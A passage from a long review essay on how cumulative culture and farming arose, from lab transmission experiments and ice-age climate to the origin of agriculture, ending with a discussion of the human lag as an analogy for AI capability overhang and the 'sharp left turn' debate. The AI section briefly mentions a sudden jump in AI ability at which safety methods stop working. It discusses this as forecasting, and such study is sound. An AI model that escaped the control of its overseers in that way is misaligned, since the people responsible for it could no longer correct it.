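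Caldwell and Millen found no such benefit with paper planes. They ran ten chains of ten people in each of three conditions, in which learners could watch one, two or three others. Planes improved significantly along the chains when learners could watch one person (p = 0.005) or two (p = 0.016), but not three (p = 0.145). The conditions did not differ significantly overall.

A lack of time may have been the problem. To give everyone five minutes to build, the researchers had to replace a member of the largest groups every 100 seconds, so learners had little time to study any one plane. A later experiment by Nicolas Fay and colleagues had a similar result, with improvement only when people learned from one predecessor rather than two or four. As Derex and Mesoudi point out, participants had to watch every predecessor for 90 seconds, in random order, whereas people in Henrich's model choose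 the best person to copy.

That is a fair defense of the model, but it also means that larger numbers help only if learners can find the best teachers and spend enough time with them. Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments that support an effect of group size, but acknowledge that most of these also let people combine ideas from several teachers, which Henrich's model does not include. The groups were also very small, and an experiment with 16 players cannot test the critical numbers from Henrich's equations, which range from dozens to thousands of learners depending on the craft.

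### When less contact helps

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, kept group size at six and varied the contact between members. Players had 72 attempts to make a remedy for a virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Certain combinations produced a new ingredient that players could use in better combinations. Discoveries followed two separate paths, and players had to complete three steps on each path before they could combine the two and go further.

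In fully connected groups, each player saw everyone else's remedies after each attempt. In partially connected groups, players worked in three pairs, and from the 36th attempt onward one player occasionally visited another pair. Half of the fully connected groups completed the first line and a third completed the second, but none completed both. Seven of the 12 partially connected groups completed both lines and then combined them.

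Fully connected groups did better at first. But players usually adopted a successful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so the whole group was soon developing the same line of remedies. On average, these groups found their best remedy after only 35 attempts.

The researchers designed the game so that progress eventually required both lines. Learning a new ingredient took no effort, so an isolated pair could not lose a skill, as a small band of foragers might. In an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, players searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump anywhere on it. Better-connected groups did better. How much isolation helps therefore depends on whether a technology develops along separate lines that people can later combine.

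Derex and Boyd suggest that this happened in the Upper Paleolithic, when ornaments and materials from distant places point to wider contact between groups. They predict that among populations of equal size, those with more markers of group identity will have more complex culture. Archaeologists could test this, although they would need to separate the effects of contact from those of population growth.

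### How forager children learn

A generation in these experiments lasts minutes. The participants are mostly students, and the tasks have a clear score and plenty of room for improvement, so people nearly always know what counts as better. A forager may need many hunts to find out whether a new spear point is worth the trouble. Foragers also have far more people to learn from than the participants do. Derex and Mesoudi cite a study of two forager populations in which a person typically interacts with more than 300 adults of the same sex in a lifetime, compared with about 20 for a male chimpanzee.

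Foragers' education also depends less on exact copying than the ratchet argument suggests. The playgroups that Sterelny and Hiscock describe are the second of three stages of learning. Toddlers learn mainly from their parents, and adolescents mainly from adults, often close relatives. Most children have basic adult skills by their early teens. Adults mostly save explicit teaching for social rules, specialized knowledge and the hardest crafts. Children pick up much of the rest by joining in adult work and overhearing talk around the camp.

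Imitation would be of little use for many of the skills these children need. A tracker has to interpret prints that overlap, fade and vary with the ground, an ability that can't be reduced to a set of movements. Even making a hand axe requires judgment, because every stone has a different shape and breaks differently. Children who practice can notice and correct their mistakes, so a missed step matters much less than in the calculation above.

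On this account, the conditions for practice are more of a bottleneck than the accuracy of copying. Children need adults who can support them, safety from predators, and tools that nobody minds them breaking. These conditions vary from place to place and can improve or worsen, which could help explain why African innovations came and went among people with the same abilities. But every living forager child has a modern brain and language, so the ethnographic evidence cannot show how well play and practice would have worked for people who had neither. Recipes such as the one for manioc also still have to pass from one person to the next almost unchanged.

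## Climate, population and the origin of farming

Ice Age foragers taught their children crafts as demanding as those of early farmers, but archaeologists have found no farmers among them. After the Holocene began, about 11,700 years ago, people in several parts of the world took up farming independently. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, count at least 11 independent centers, five of which are in the table. Most of the dates come from Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, while those for maize and rice come from *Multi-isotope analysis of mammal bones provides environmental context* and *Unravelling domestication*.

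| Region | Early crops | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Western Asia | Wheat, barley, lentils, peas | From 11,600 years ago |
| Mexico | Squash, then maize | Squash by 10,000 years ago, maize before 9,000 |
| North China | Millets | Well-developed farming by 8,500 years ago |
| Central China | Rice | Plants adapting to fields about 6,000 years ago |
| Eastern North America | Sunflower, goosefoot, marsh elder, squash | 6,000 years ago |

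These dates mark different stages. Wild cereals scatter their seeds when ripe, while domesticated ones hold them until someone threshes the plant. Larson and colleagues report that seed retention took 2,000 to 4,000 years to become fixed in wheat, barley and rice, so people seem to have cultivated wild plants for many centuries before the plants looked domesticated. They also find that domestication falls mainly into two periods, 12,000 to 9,000 and 7,000 to 4,000 years ago, so the origins of farming are close together only relative to the 300,000 years our species has existed.

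### The climate hypothesis

Richerson and colleagues argue that farming was impossible in the last ice age because the climate was too changeable and too dry, and the air contained too little carbon dioxide.

Much of Richerson and colleagues' evidence comes from Greenland ice, which preserves a layered record of past climate. Oxygen isotopes in each layer indicate temperature, and calcium indicates how much dust was blowing off dry land. During the ice age, temperature and dust both swung sharply over centuries and millennia, with spikes of warmth or cold that lasted only a decade or two. Farming did not begin in Greenland, so they also collected records from warmer places. Off California, sea temperatures fluctuated by about 8°C between 60 and 18 ka, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. In southern Italy, pollen from a lake records large changes in tree cover within about a century.

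Such swings would hurt farmers more than foragers, because farmers depend on a few species. Bad weather still destroys roughly 10 percent of a typical country's crops. Richerson and colleagues suggest that disasters now seen once a century might have come once a decade. Stored grain can feed a household through the winter but not through several failed harvests. Foragers can switch foods. Californians who lived largely on acorns gathered them from several kinds of oak, whose crops tend to fail in different years.

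Slower climate swings would also have hindered the development of farming, because people need time to work out a balanced diet based on plants, make the right tools and reorganize their working year. Even in western Asia, the fastest known case, the change from ordinary foraging to village farming took about 4,000 years. In the ice age, a region's wild plants might have changed before its people could complete that transition.

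This part of the argument extrapolates from Greenland, assuming that year-to-year weather became more variable by about as much in places suitable for farming. Few records are detailed enough to test that assumption.

### Why low carbon dioxide cuts yields

The idea that low carbon dioxide delayed farming is easier to test. The gas rose from about 190 parts per million in the last ice age to about 250 at the start of the Holocene. Plants make sugars from carbon dioxide that enters through pores in their leaves. When the gas is scarce they make less sugar, and if they compensate with more pores they lose more water, which is a serious problem in a dry climate. Since the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere, its rise reached every continent at once. Sage (1995), in *Was low atmospheric CO2 during the Pleistocene a limiting factor for the origin of agriculture?*, argued that farming began in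 distant regions at about the same time, which pointed to a global cause of this kind.

In *Yield responses of wild C3 and C4 crop progenitors to sub-ambient CO2* (2016), Cunniff, Jones and colleagues grew wild relatives of four crops in closed chambers, with carbon dioxide at about 180 or 270 parts per million. At the higher level, wild wheat and barley produced about 50 percent more grain. They grew more stems with fertile heads, and more and larger seeds. Wild millets gained only 10 to 15 percent, because their photosynthesis concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf. Seeds that developed at the lower level also germinated less well.

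On these figures, an ice-age farmer in western Asia would have harvested about two-thirds as much wheat as a Holocene farmer from the same field. A millet farmer in north China would have harvested about nine-tenths as much, so low carbon dioxide alone can hardly explain why nobody farmed millet earlier. But the experimenters watered their plants regularly, and the losses might have been greater in dry soil. Low carbon dioxide would also have reduced the yield of the wild plants people gathered, so it would have made hunting more attractive than gathering or farming.

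Low carbon dioxide may even have helped farmers in the long run. *Seed size effects on plant establishment under low atmospheric CO2* suggests that low levels of the gas favored plants with large seeds over the past few million years, and these plants were the most likely to attract the first farmers.

The Holocene climate may not have suited the wild ancestors of crops better than the climate before it. Roe and Arranz-Otaegui (2026), in *Biogeography of crop progenitors and wild plant resources in the terminal Pleistocene*, used climate simulations and the present distributions of 65 plant species to estimate where each could have grown in western Asia between 14,700 and 8,300 years ago. They found that the area suitable for a species shrank by about 25 percent on average as the Holocene began. Many of these plants seem to have been well adapted to cold, dry conditions.

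This is evidence against the idea that warmth simply spread wild wheat and barley across the region. It weakens the argument about variability less, since a plant can have a large range and still give unreliable harvests. The models also estimated each plant's needs from where it grows today, under modern carbon dioxide levels, and had mixed success predicting which species archaeologists had found at particular sites.

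### Competition between farmers and foragers

Richerson and colleagues also claim that once the climate allowed farming, it was bound to take over in the long run. Farming feeds more people than foraging does on the same land. As farmers grow in number, they can buy land from foragers, persuade them to farm or drive them out. Even peaceful farmers hunt the local game and collect the best wild plants, leaving less for foragers. Richerson and colleagues call this a competitive ratchet. Unlike the ratchet in cumulative culture, it depends on one group outgrowing another, and it can work even if farmers eat worse than foragers.

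Maize became a staple in Mexico only about 4,000 years ago, some 5,000 years after people had domesticated it. At first it was only a supplement for mobile groups. *The story of maize, written in bones* (Guarino, 2026) describes an analysis of about 200 deer and rabbit bones from the Tehuacán Valley, which found that maize reached the highlands around 6,000 years ago, during one of the wettest periods of the Holocene. There it crossed with a hardier wild relative.

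In Japan, the Jomon people lived in settled villages, ate many plants and made large amounts of pottery by 11,000 years ago, but the first clear domesticated plants there are only about 3,000 years old. Native Californians and Aboriginal Australians did not farm before Europeans arrived. Richerson and colleagues treat these as slow cases, in which people were using plants more intensively but had not yet started farming. That may be right, but it makes the claim that farming was compulsory hard to refute, because any region without farming can be described as needing more time.

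### Ohalo II and the Natufians

People in western Asia were harvesting cereals long before they farmed them. The best early evidence comes from Ohalo II, a camp on the shore of the Sea of Galilee where foragers lived 23,000 years ago, during the coldest part of the last ice age. *Composite sickles and cereal harvesting methods at 23,000-years-old Ohalo II, Israel* describes five flint blades with a gloss that comes from cutting cereals. The foragers held some blades in the hand and set others in handles, and they cut the plants just before the grain was ripe enough to fall. *Contextualizing wild cereal harvesting at Middle Palaeolithic Ghar-e Boof* describes people gathering wild cereals even earlier, in the Zagros mountains of Iran.

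Ohalo II is strong evidence that farming was not delayed because people didn't know grass seeds were edible or lacked sickles. The site also shows that wild cereals were worth harvesting when carbon dioxide was near its lowest. But the sickle blades had been used little, and nobody in the region is known to have made cereals central to their way of life for another 8,000 years.

The Natufians, who lived in the Levant from about 15,000 to 11,500 years ago, came much closer. They built permanent settlements, stored food and had many grinding tools. According to the University of Haifa's *The Natufians Developed a Sophisticated Harvesting Technique for Wild Cereals*, Iris Groman-Yaroslavski and colleagues examined 158 Natufian sickle blades from two sites and found wear consistent with cereal harvesting on all of them. The researchers compared this wear with that on replica sickles and found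 that the Natufians had cut both half-ripe and riper plants, so the harvest probably lasted several weeks. About half the blades had been used for an especially long time.

The researchers infer that the Natufians also sowed some of the grain, because cutting cereals before they drop their seeds leaves fewer seeds to grow the next year. They may have, but sickle wear is evidence only of harvesting. The Natufians might have missed enough seeds for a wild stand to recover, or moved to another stand.

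Signs of early cultivation are still hard to interpret even after the Natufians. Archaeologists had taken larger grains at early Holocene sites as evidence that people were tilling the soil and so favoring plants with bigger seeds. Jade Whitlam, Cheryl Makarewicz and colleagues tested this idea at Sharara and el-Hemmeh in Jordan, as Archäologie Online's *Neue Einblicke in die frühesten Phasen der Getreidedomestizierung* reports. Some of the barley and wheat grains were as large as domesticated ones, but the earliest grains had wild shapes, and the weeds found with them came from ground that people had hardly disturbed. Carbon isotopes in the grains suggested that they were large because growing conditions were good.

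The end of the Natufian period offers a partial test of the climate hypothesis. The Natufians had settled down during a warm spell. During the Younger Dryas, between about 12,900 and 11,600 years ago, the climate became cold and unstable again, and many of them returned to a more mobile life. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout, so a shortage of it cannot explain why they became more mobile. But cold, drought and instability came together, so it is unclear from this episode which mattered most.

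Some archaeologists, including Ofer Bar-Yosef, think instead that hardship in the Younger Dryas pushed late Natufians into their first experiments with cultivation. Richerson and colleagues reply that the last ice age had about 15 similar downturns, none of which led to farming. Radiocarbon dates are unusually imprecise for the centuries around 11,600 years ago, so it is hard to tell whether cultivation began just before or just after the climate improved.

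### Population pressure and broader diets

In 1977 Mark Cohen proposed that the world's population grew slowly through the Pleistocene until foraging could no longer feed everyone. Richerson and colleagues tested the timing with a standard model in which growth slows as a population nears the largest number its land can support:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *N* is the population, *K* is the largest number the land can support and *r* is the growth rate when food is plentiful. If *z* is the proportion *N*/*K*, the time to get from *z*₀ to *z* is

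T = (1/*r*) ln[*z*(1 − *z*₀) / (*z*₀(1 − *z*))]

A population growing at 1 percent a year goes from 1 percent to 99 percent of its maximum in about 920 years. Even at 0.1 percent a year, this would take about 9,200 years. Starting with 10,000 people and growing at 1 percent, foragers could fill the Old World at one person per square kilometer in about 1,400 years. Upper Paleolithic people had over 30,000 years to do so.

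Population pressure must therefore have been common long before farming, so it cannot explain why people began to farm when they did, though it could still have given them a reason to try. Upper Paleolithic people often ate more small mammals and birds than earlier people had. These animals are lean, and people can safely get only part of their energy from lean meat, so people who ate many of them probably needed more plant food too. Grinding stones and small flaked tools increased more sharply after about 15,000 years ago.

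*Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) proposes testing a related explanation, that people turned to farming because they had killed off the largest animals. If this is right, the dates of the first farms should follow the local loss of large prey more closely than the steadying of the climate. Large prey disappeared at different times in different places, so the test could separate the two causes. Both could also have contributed, if scarce game made people want more plant food and a steadier climate made plants dependable enough to provide it.

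### Seasons and property

In an economic explanation, *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (Matranga 2024) argues that farming followed an increase in the difference between seasons. Foragers who faced a long lean season had to store food, and they settled beside their stores because the food was hard to carry. This made it easier for them to take up farming. Matranga compared global climate data with the dates of early farming and found that people in places with larger seasonal differences were more likely to invent farming and quicker to adopt it from their neighbors.

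The Natufians fit this sequence, but people in Mexico grew squash and maize for thousands of years while remaining mobile. The Jomon lived in villages but did not go on to farm. Matranga's explanation is compatible with an important part of the climate hypothesis, because storing food for winter works best when the following summer is reliable.

In *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, Bowles and Choi (2019) ask why people took up farming when, in their view, it was at first no more productive than foraging. Someone who sows a field also needs to know that the neighbors will not harvest it, and many foragers expect food to be shared. Bowles and Choi propose that a few settled foraging groups already recognized private possessions, and that farming benefited those groups because a field or a herd is easier to own and defend than scattered wild food.

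They supported this with a simulation of early foragers. NPR's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013) reports that farming arose only in simulated groups with private property, and that farming and property then helped each other spread. Bowles called the idea an informed theory. The simulation shows that the idea is coherent, but archaeologists have no direct record of who owned Natufian wheat patches. Renfrew thought that ideas of property developed largely after people began herding and sowing fields, and archaeologists cannot easily tell from the remains of early villages which came first.

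Property rights also don't explain why farming began when it did. If they depended on settled life, and settled life depended on reliable local food, then the timing still depended on the climate.

### The last interglacial

Any explanation that relies on a favorable climate has to account for why, as far as anyone knows, nobody farmed during the last interglacial, a warm period from about 130 to 115 ka. *Homo sapiens* was living in Africa and, for at least part of that time, in the Levant.

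Richerson and colleagues answered that people were then "neither cognitively nor culturally capable" of developing farming. The cognitive part of that answer now looks weak, because people had made beads at Bizmoune by 142 ka and were heating silcrete at Hoedjiespunt during the interglacial. But it is not entirely ruled out, because the separation of living populations shows only that people probably had their shared abilities by about 100 ka, and cognition could have changed between the start of the interglacial and that date.

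The cultural half of the argument is stronger. Archaeologists have found none of the specialized equipment for harvesting and processing plants expected of people moving toward farming. By the Holocene, foragers in the Levant had inherited thousands of years of experience with sickles, grinding stones and food storage.

Small populations might also have contributed to the delay, since fewer people produce fewer ideas. But a population can fill its territory quickly, so these populations cannot have been small for lack of time to grow. Disease, local drought or methods of getting food that could support few people would have had to keep them small. If the limit was how people got food, the population explanation is partly another version of the argument about knowledge.

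Though warm, the last interglacial may also have had a less stable climate than the Holocene. Antarctic ice shows a short, sharp peak of warmth in each of the four interglacials before the Holocene, which instead has a long plateau. One Greenland ice core seemed to show large climate swings in the last interglacial, but a second core nearby did not match it, probably because moving ice had disturbed the layers. Other records also conflict, and some indicate a stable period from about 127 to 117 ka, almost as long as the Holocene. Carbon dioxide levels in the last interglacial do not support the climate hypothesis, because they were higher than at the start of the Holocene and stayed high for about 20,000 years.

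If the last interglacial did have a stable period, a good climate was not enough to start farming. Ten thousand years was ample time for farming to develop in Holocene western Asia but barely enough in some other regions, and people in the last interglacial probably began with much less relevant knowledge. Their failure to farm is therefore a serious objection to climate as a complete explanation, though it does not show that farming was possible in the ice age that followed.

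### Independent origins and a late genetic change

The first farmers of Mexico, China and western Asia belonged to populations that had been separate for many thousands of years. If a new mutation had made farming possible, it would have had to arise in each one within a few millennia or spread across continents shortly beforehand. Even a very useful mutation would need thousands of years to reach everyone in a single population, and rising seas had by then separated the Americas from Asia. A late genetic change is therefore a very poor explanation for the end of the second lag. This argument does not apply to a much earlier change, which all these populations would have inherited.

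Coincidence is not a good explanation either. Richerson and colleagues list seven fairly well-understood centers of farming. If people had been able to farm since 50 ka, and each center had been equally likely to begin at any time since then, the chance of all seven beginning within the last 11,700 years would be about 1 in 26,000.

That calculation assumes farming never became more likely as people learned more. If knowledge was growing everywhere, late origins would be less surprising. But separate populations would still have had to reach the necessary level of knowledge at similar times, after tens of thousands of years of different experience. A worldwide change in climate and carbon dioxide is a simpler explanation for the similar timing.

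It explains much less about what followed. Eastern North Americans domesticated their first plants more than 5,000 years after people in western Asia, although carbon dioxide had risen equally in both places. Some regions had wild plants that responded better to cultivation, and some had such good foraging that planting offered little gain. *Unravelling domestication* notes that people began farming in settings as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains, and rejects any single cause. Local conditions could have determined how long after the ice age each region took to start farming. Once farming fed more people, it could also strengthen the feedback between population and new ideas, which seems to have been too weak during the ice age to produce a takeoff.

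## The lag as an analogy for AI overhang

If the ice-age climate kept people from farming, they had abilities they could not fully use for tens of thousands of years, which is what forecasters of AI progress call an overhang. Once whatever was missing arrives, gains can come fast. Some forecasters cite human history as evidence that AI progress could suddenly speed up. How good that evidence is depends on what built up during the lag, and on whether anything similar is building up in AI.

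### Kinds of overhang

Forecasters use "overhang" for at least three situations. One is a hardware overhang, in which computer chips exist before anyone knows how to use them well. Suppose companies have enough chips to run 1,000 copies of an AI system that works as well as a human researcher. If someone then finds a method that needs a hundredth of the computing power, the companies can run 100,000 copies on the same chips.

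An AI model may also have abilities that nobody has drawn out. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may be an example. They arrived in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster at about that time. Developers had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This may have released abilities that earlier training had left unused, or it may have taught the models something new, and test scores cannot show which happened. Epoch AI also cautions that the speedup may not extend beyond fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

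The third kind is slow adoption. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI tools can do and what most people do with them. OpenAI found that, among subscribers to the same paid plan, users at the 95th percentile used seven times as much model reasoning as the median user. OpenAI sells these tools, so it has an interest in finding that people use them too little. It concedes that comparing users is an imperfect measure, because even the heaviest users may not reach the tools' limits. Some light users may also have easier questions.

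Each human lag can be described in the same terms:

| Case | What had built up | What was missing | What may have released it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lag | The capacity for language and invention | Enough people in regular contact, and time for children to practice | Larger, better-connected populations |
| Second lag | That capacity, plus knowledge of wild cereals, sickles and storage | A steady climate and enough carbon dioxide | The start of the Holocene |
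| Hardware overhang | Chips | An efficient method | A discovery |
| Unused model ability | Abilities gained in training | A way to draw them out | Further training or better instructions |
| Slow adoption | Tools that work | Skills, procedures and trust | Training and reorganized work |

### What an overhang predicts

Suppose a society's potential grows by 1 unit a year for a century, but people can use only 10 units until they have some missing complement. When the complement arrives, they might work through the backlog of 90 units in five years. With the new unit added each year, gains would be 19 units a year during that time. Once the backlog was gone, gains would fall back to 1 unit a year. An overhang should therefore show up as a buildup of unused potential, then a trigger, a burst of gains and a slowdown.

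If conditions merely limited the pace of innovation, there would be no backlog to work through. Innovation would rise and fall with population size, contact between people and the climate. Techniques would disappear when conditions worsened, and progress would resume only as fast as better conditions allowed.

The first lag looks more like a result of limiting conditions. Innovations in Africa appeared and disappeared, and no single trigger explains when they became common. People who lost a technique could still learn it, but someone had to reinvent it first.

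The second lag looks more like an overhang. Foragers at Ohalo II were cutting wild cereals with sickles more than 11,000 years before anyone farmed them, and people in several separate regions began farming within a few millennia of the change in climate. But the gains were fast only in comparison with the lag. Crops took thousands of years to become fully domesticated, and cities appeared even later.

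Population growth kept accelerating until the 1960s, so the expected slowdown did not follow either. Kremer's feedback loop between people and ideas produces that kind of acceleration without any backlog. People do not use up a capacity to learn as they might use up a stock of idle chips, so one could still call the lag an overhang. But the word would then mean only that people could have done things earlier than they did, which is little help in predicting how fast progress should be afterwards.

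### Culture as a one-time gain

The best-known dispute over this analogy concerns the "sharp left turn", AI researcher Nate Soares's term for a sudden rise in an AI system's general ability, at which point the methods for keeping it safe stop working. In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that human evolution is no evidence that this will happen, in an essay that won first prize in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit wrote a critical response, as did the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*.

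Pope argues that humans took off because culture let them pass on far more of what they learned. Evolution changes a species' genes slightly in each generation, while each animal learns throughout its life. Without culture, nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies. Pope assumed that a human brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If culture preserved even one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

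AI developers do not waste learning this way. They put most of their computing power into training a single large model, instead of letting millions of models learn and then deleting them. They train each new model from scratch, but each one uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing all the earlier training would add relatively little. Pope concluded that the gain humans made from culture is not available in AI.

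His figure of 100,000 should not be taken as a measurement, because an adjustment in one brain is not equivalent to a genetic change in a species. The general point that learning is much faster than genetic change does not depend on the figure.

Kulveit objected that many animals pass on what they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, some parents teach, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in certain parts of the brain respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another do the same thing, which should make imitation easier. Kulveit found it suspicious that only humans had managed a takeoff if passing on learning was enough to cause one.

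Kulveit suggested that our ancestors may have had adequate ways to pass on knowledge but lacked something worth passing on. In his hypothetical example, anyone who repeats one particular string of 128 bits gains a large survival advantage. An animal could be well able to copy the string and still never come across it. Symbolic language might have been a discovery of this sort, like plugging a modem into a telephone line that had previously carried only voices. Progress that depends on such a discovery could come very suddenly, in AI as in evolution. Kulveit did not predict that it would, but he thought the human case was too poorly understood to rule it out, and he shared Pope's doubts about drawing strong conclusions from that case.

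Pope answered that human culture gives each generation a bigger head start than the last, whereas what other animals pass on gives every generation the same one. He explained the difference by saying that the animals' channels for passing on information were already full, which Kulveit disputed.

The laboratory evidence partly supports both of them. Bumblebees and chimpanzees can learn from others what they do not work out alone, as Kulveit would expect, but in those experiments they did not improve on what they learned. The experiments do not show whether the animals lacked capacity, useful inventions or reasons to try.

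The dates are a bigger difficulty for Pope. Step counts suggest that people were building on inherited knowledge by about 600 ka, so if he has identified the right mechanism, it was at work for almost 600,000 years before anyone farmed. Pope allows for this by treating the preservation of learning as necessary but not sufficient for a takeoff. His account can then explain why human culture eventually outpaced evolution, but not why that took so long.

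### How much one case can show

Mowshowitz objected to Pope's standard of evidence. He argued that if a past case counts only when its exact mechanism applies to the new one, people would have to give up most comparisons with history. He imagined a world where civilization had developed through slow, steady gains over millions of years. He argued that people there would reasonably worry less about sudden jumps in AI, so people in our world should worry more.

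Pope replied with probabilities. Suppose that someone gives a 20 percent chance to a general tendency for learning systems to make sudden jumps, and that this tendency would have made the human jump certain. How far the human case should change their mind depends on how likely the jump would have been without it:

| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Chance of a general tendency, given that the jump happened |
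|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 1% | 96% |

Pope believed that the peculiar way evolution works made the human jump nearly certain, which corresponds to the top row. If he was right, the jump is no evidence of a general tendency. Mowshowitz agreed that this would follow if the outcome had been practically inevitable, but doubted that most people would have found it obvious in advance. Kulveit's objection also applies, because nobody can be confident of the top row without knowing what caused the human takeoff. The archaeological evidence leaves the cause uncertain enough that some rise above 20 percent seems reasonable, but it gives little guidance on how large the rise should be.

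The calculation also treats the human jump as a single event. Mowshowitz himself described a series of stages, with cultural transmission lasting tens of thousands of years, farming civilization millennia, industrial civilization centuries, and the information age decades. An AI takeoff lasting a few years would continue that pattern. But people know recent history in more detail and can divide it into shorter stages, much as archaeologists find faster change when they compare layers closer together in time. A feedback loop would also shorten the stages, even without an overhang.

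Pope thought rapid progress could still happen if AI systems did AI research, or if they sought out new training data that made them more capable. Mowshowitz considered these close parallels to humans working out how to teach other humans, but Pope saw only a loose resemblance. He expected smaller jumps from both, and thought developers would have time to experiment as the systems improved.

### Farming as a second jump

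A participant in the online discussion of Kulveit's response raised the different objection that early *Homo sapiens* had only a moderate advantage over other humans, and thought farming was a better candidate for a sharp turn. Pope's mechanism cannot explain farming by itself, since culture had been preserving knowledge for a very long time by then.

The participant's explanation was that the brain kept reorganizing internally between 300 and 50 ka, after it had reached its full size. This is close to Klein's hypothesis, and both have trouble explaining why living populations share the same basic capacities even though some of them had largely separated by 100 ka.

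Sarah Constantin asked in an essay whether human intelligence had a single starting point, and concluded that the archaeology is weak evidence against one. In the discussion of her essay, a reader pointed out that finding older beads and pigments closes the gap between modern bodies and modern behavior, but doesn't explain why behavior failed to accumulate over the millions of years before that, when brains were growing and behavior changed little.

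The evidence is weak because so little of what early people made survives. But if intelligence and culture developed through many partial changes, the human record offers no clear example of a fully developed ability that needed only one trigger.

Another online exchange concerned the idea that humans are barely intelligent enough for civilization. On this view, evolution raised intelligence slowly and takeoff began soon after people crossed the minimum, so there was no overhang. A critic pointed out that at least ten separate groups began farming within a few thousand years of one another. These groups are unlikely to have crossed an intelligence threshold at about the same time, so the critic preferred to explain the timing by a change in climate.

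A defender of the idea replied that the last ice age lasted only from about 115,000 to 12,000 years ago. Major changes in human evolution took 100,000 to 10 million years, so by that standard the ice age could have delayed a takeoff only briefly. If people were already intelligent enough, the takeoff should have come in the warm period before the ice age. The critic answered that either people had been just short of the threshold and another 100,000 years of evolution was enough, or selection had become stronger at some point during the ice age.

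Both of these answers involve genes, but people in the last warm period may instead have lacked the knowledge of plants that Holocene foragers inherited. If so, the ability to learn was in place early, but the knowledge that farming also required came later, so the climate was not the only thing that delayed farming.

### What is different about AI

Several of the conditions that may have held people back hardly apply to AI. Forager children need years of practice to learn a craft, and the craft can be lost if a few people who know it die. Developers can copy a trained model exactly and run as many copies as their chips allow. Skills do not degrade in the copying, so the losses in Henrich's model of small populations have no close counterpart in AI.

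AI systems can also multiply much faster than people. A human population growing at 1 percent a year takes about 230 years to grow tenfold. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Google DeepMind paper that considers 1,000 copies of a human-level system. If their number grew tenfold every year, there would be 100 million after five years. The paper argues that the growth in computing power could produce superintelligence even if no single copy became more capable than a human.

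The copies could share results almost at once, unlike Pleistocene groups separated by distance, but sharing so freely can also have drawbacks. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, groups whose members saw all of one another's results quickly settled on the same approach and got stuck. Copies of a single model start with the same knowledge, so they may be even more likely to think alike. Developers could assign them different approaches, though, without waiting thousands of years for separate traditions to develop.

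Copies of an AI model also share less of what they learn than the ease of copying suggests. Kulveit noted in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did not retain new things a user had explained to it in an earlier conversation. What one copy learns at work reaches the others only if someone builds a way to store it or includes it in later training.

Other limits remain. Copies need chips and electricity as people need food, and somebody has to build the factories and power stations. Adding more copies doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a month. Institutions can also be slow to adapt. Bowles and Choi argued that farming required rules about who owned a field, and a hospital may need rules about who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes before it lets the system treat patients.

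The human case therefore cannot be scaled down to predict AI's pace. Dividing every interval by a thousand would assume that all the constraints had eased equally, but power stations are still expensive to build even though copying has become almost free.

### Unused ability in 2026

Even people with access to AI tools may use only part of what the tools can do. According to OpenAI, 19 percent of monthly users of ChatGPT's business edition had never used it to analyze data, and 14 percent had never tried its reasoning feature. In a survey of 9,000 workers, those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. This suggests that the unused features are valuable, though the workers who saved more time may simply have jobs that suit the tools better.

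Meanwhile, the tools have improved quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original chart, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

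The difference between such scores and everyday use may not all be overhang, because the scores may overstate ability. Archaeologists face the same problem when they infer ability from behavior, since people may do less than they can, or an observer may overestimate what they can do.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the tests overestimate AI. Naam compared the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time in OpenAI's and Google's own work with the length extrapolated from METR's results. The extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Both companies have strong reasons to use their own tools well, so poor adoption is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If Naam is right, much of AI's supposed unused ability does not exist.

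These comparisons can also mix different quantities. An Anthropic study quoted on the website Ftrain compares METR's time horizon for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, with how long the company's coding tool works in one turn, before it stops or a user interrupts. The time horizon was nearly five hours, but only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. According to the study, the time horizon measures how long a person would need for the task, not how long the model runs. A model might finish such a task in half an hour, so the gap between the two figures does not by itself show unused ability.

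### Whether AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems are already making AI research faster, progress could accelerate even without an overhang. In late 2026, METR staff studied this at Anthropic by interviewing employees and examining internal data for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

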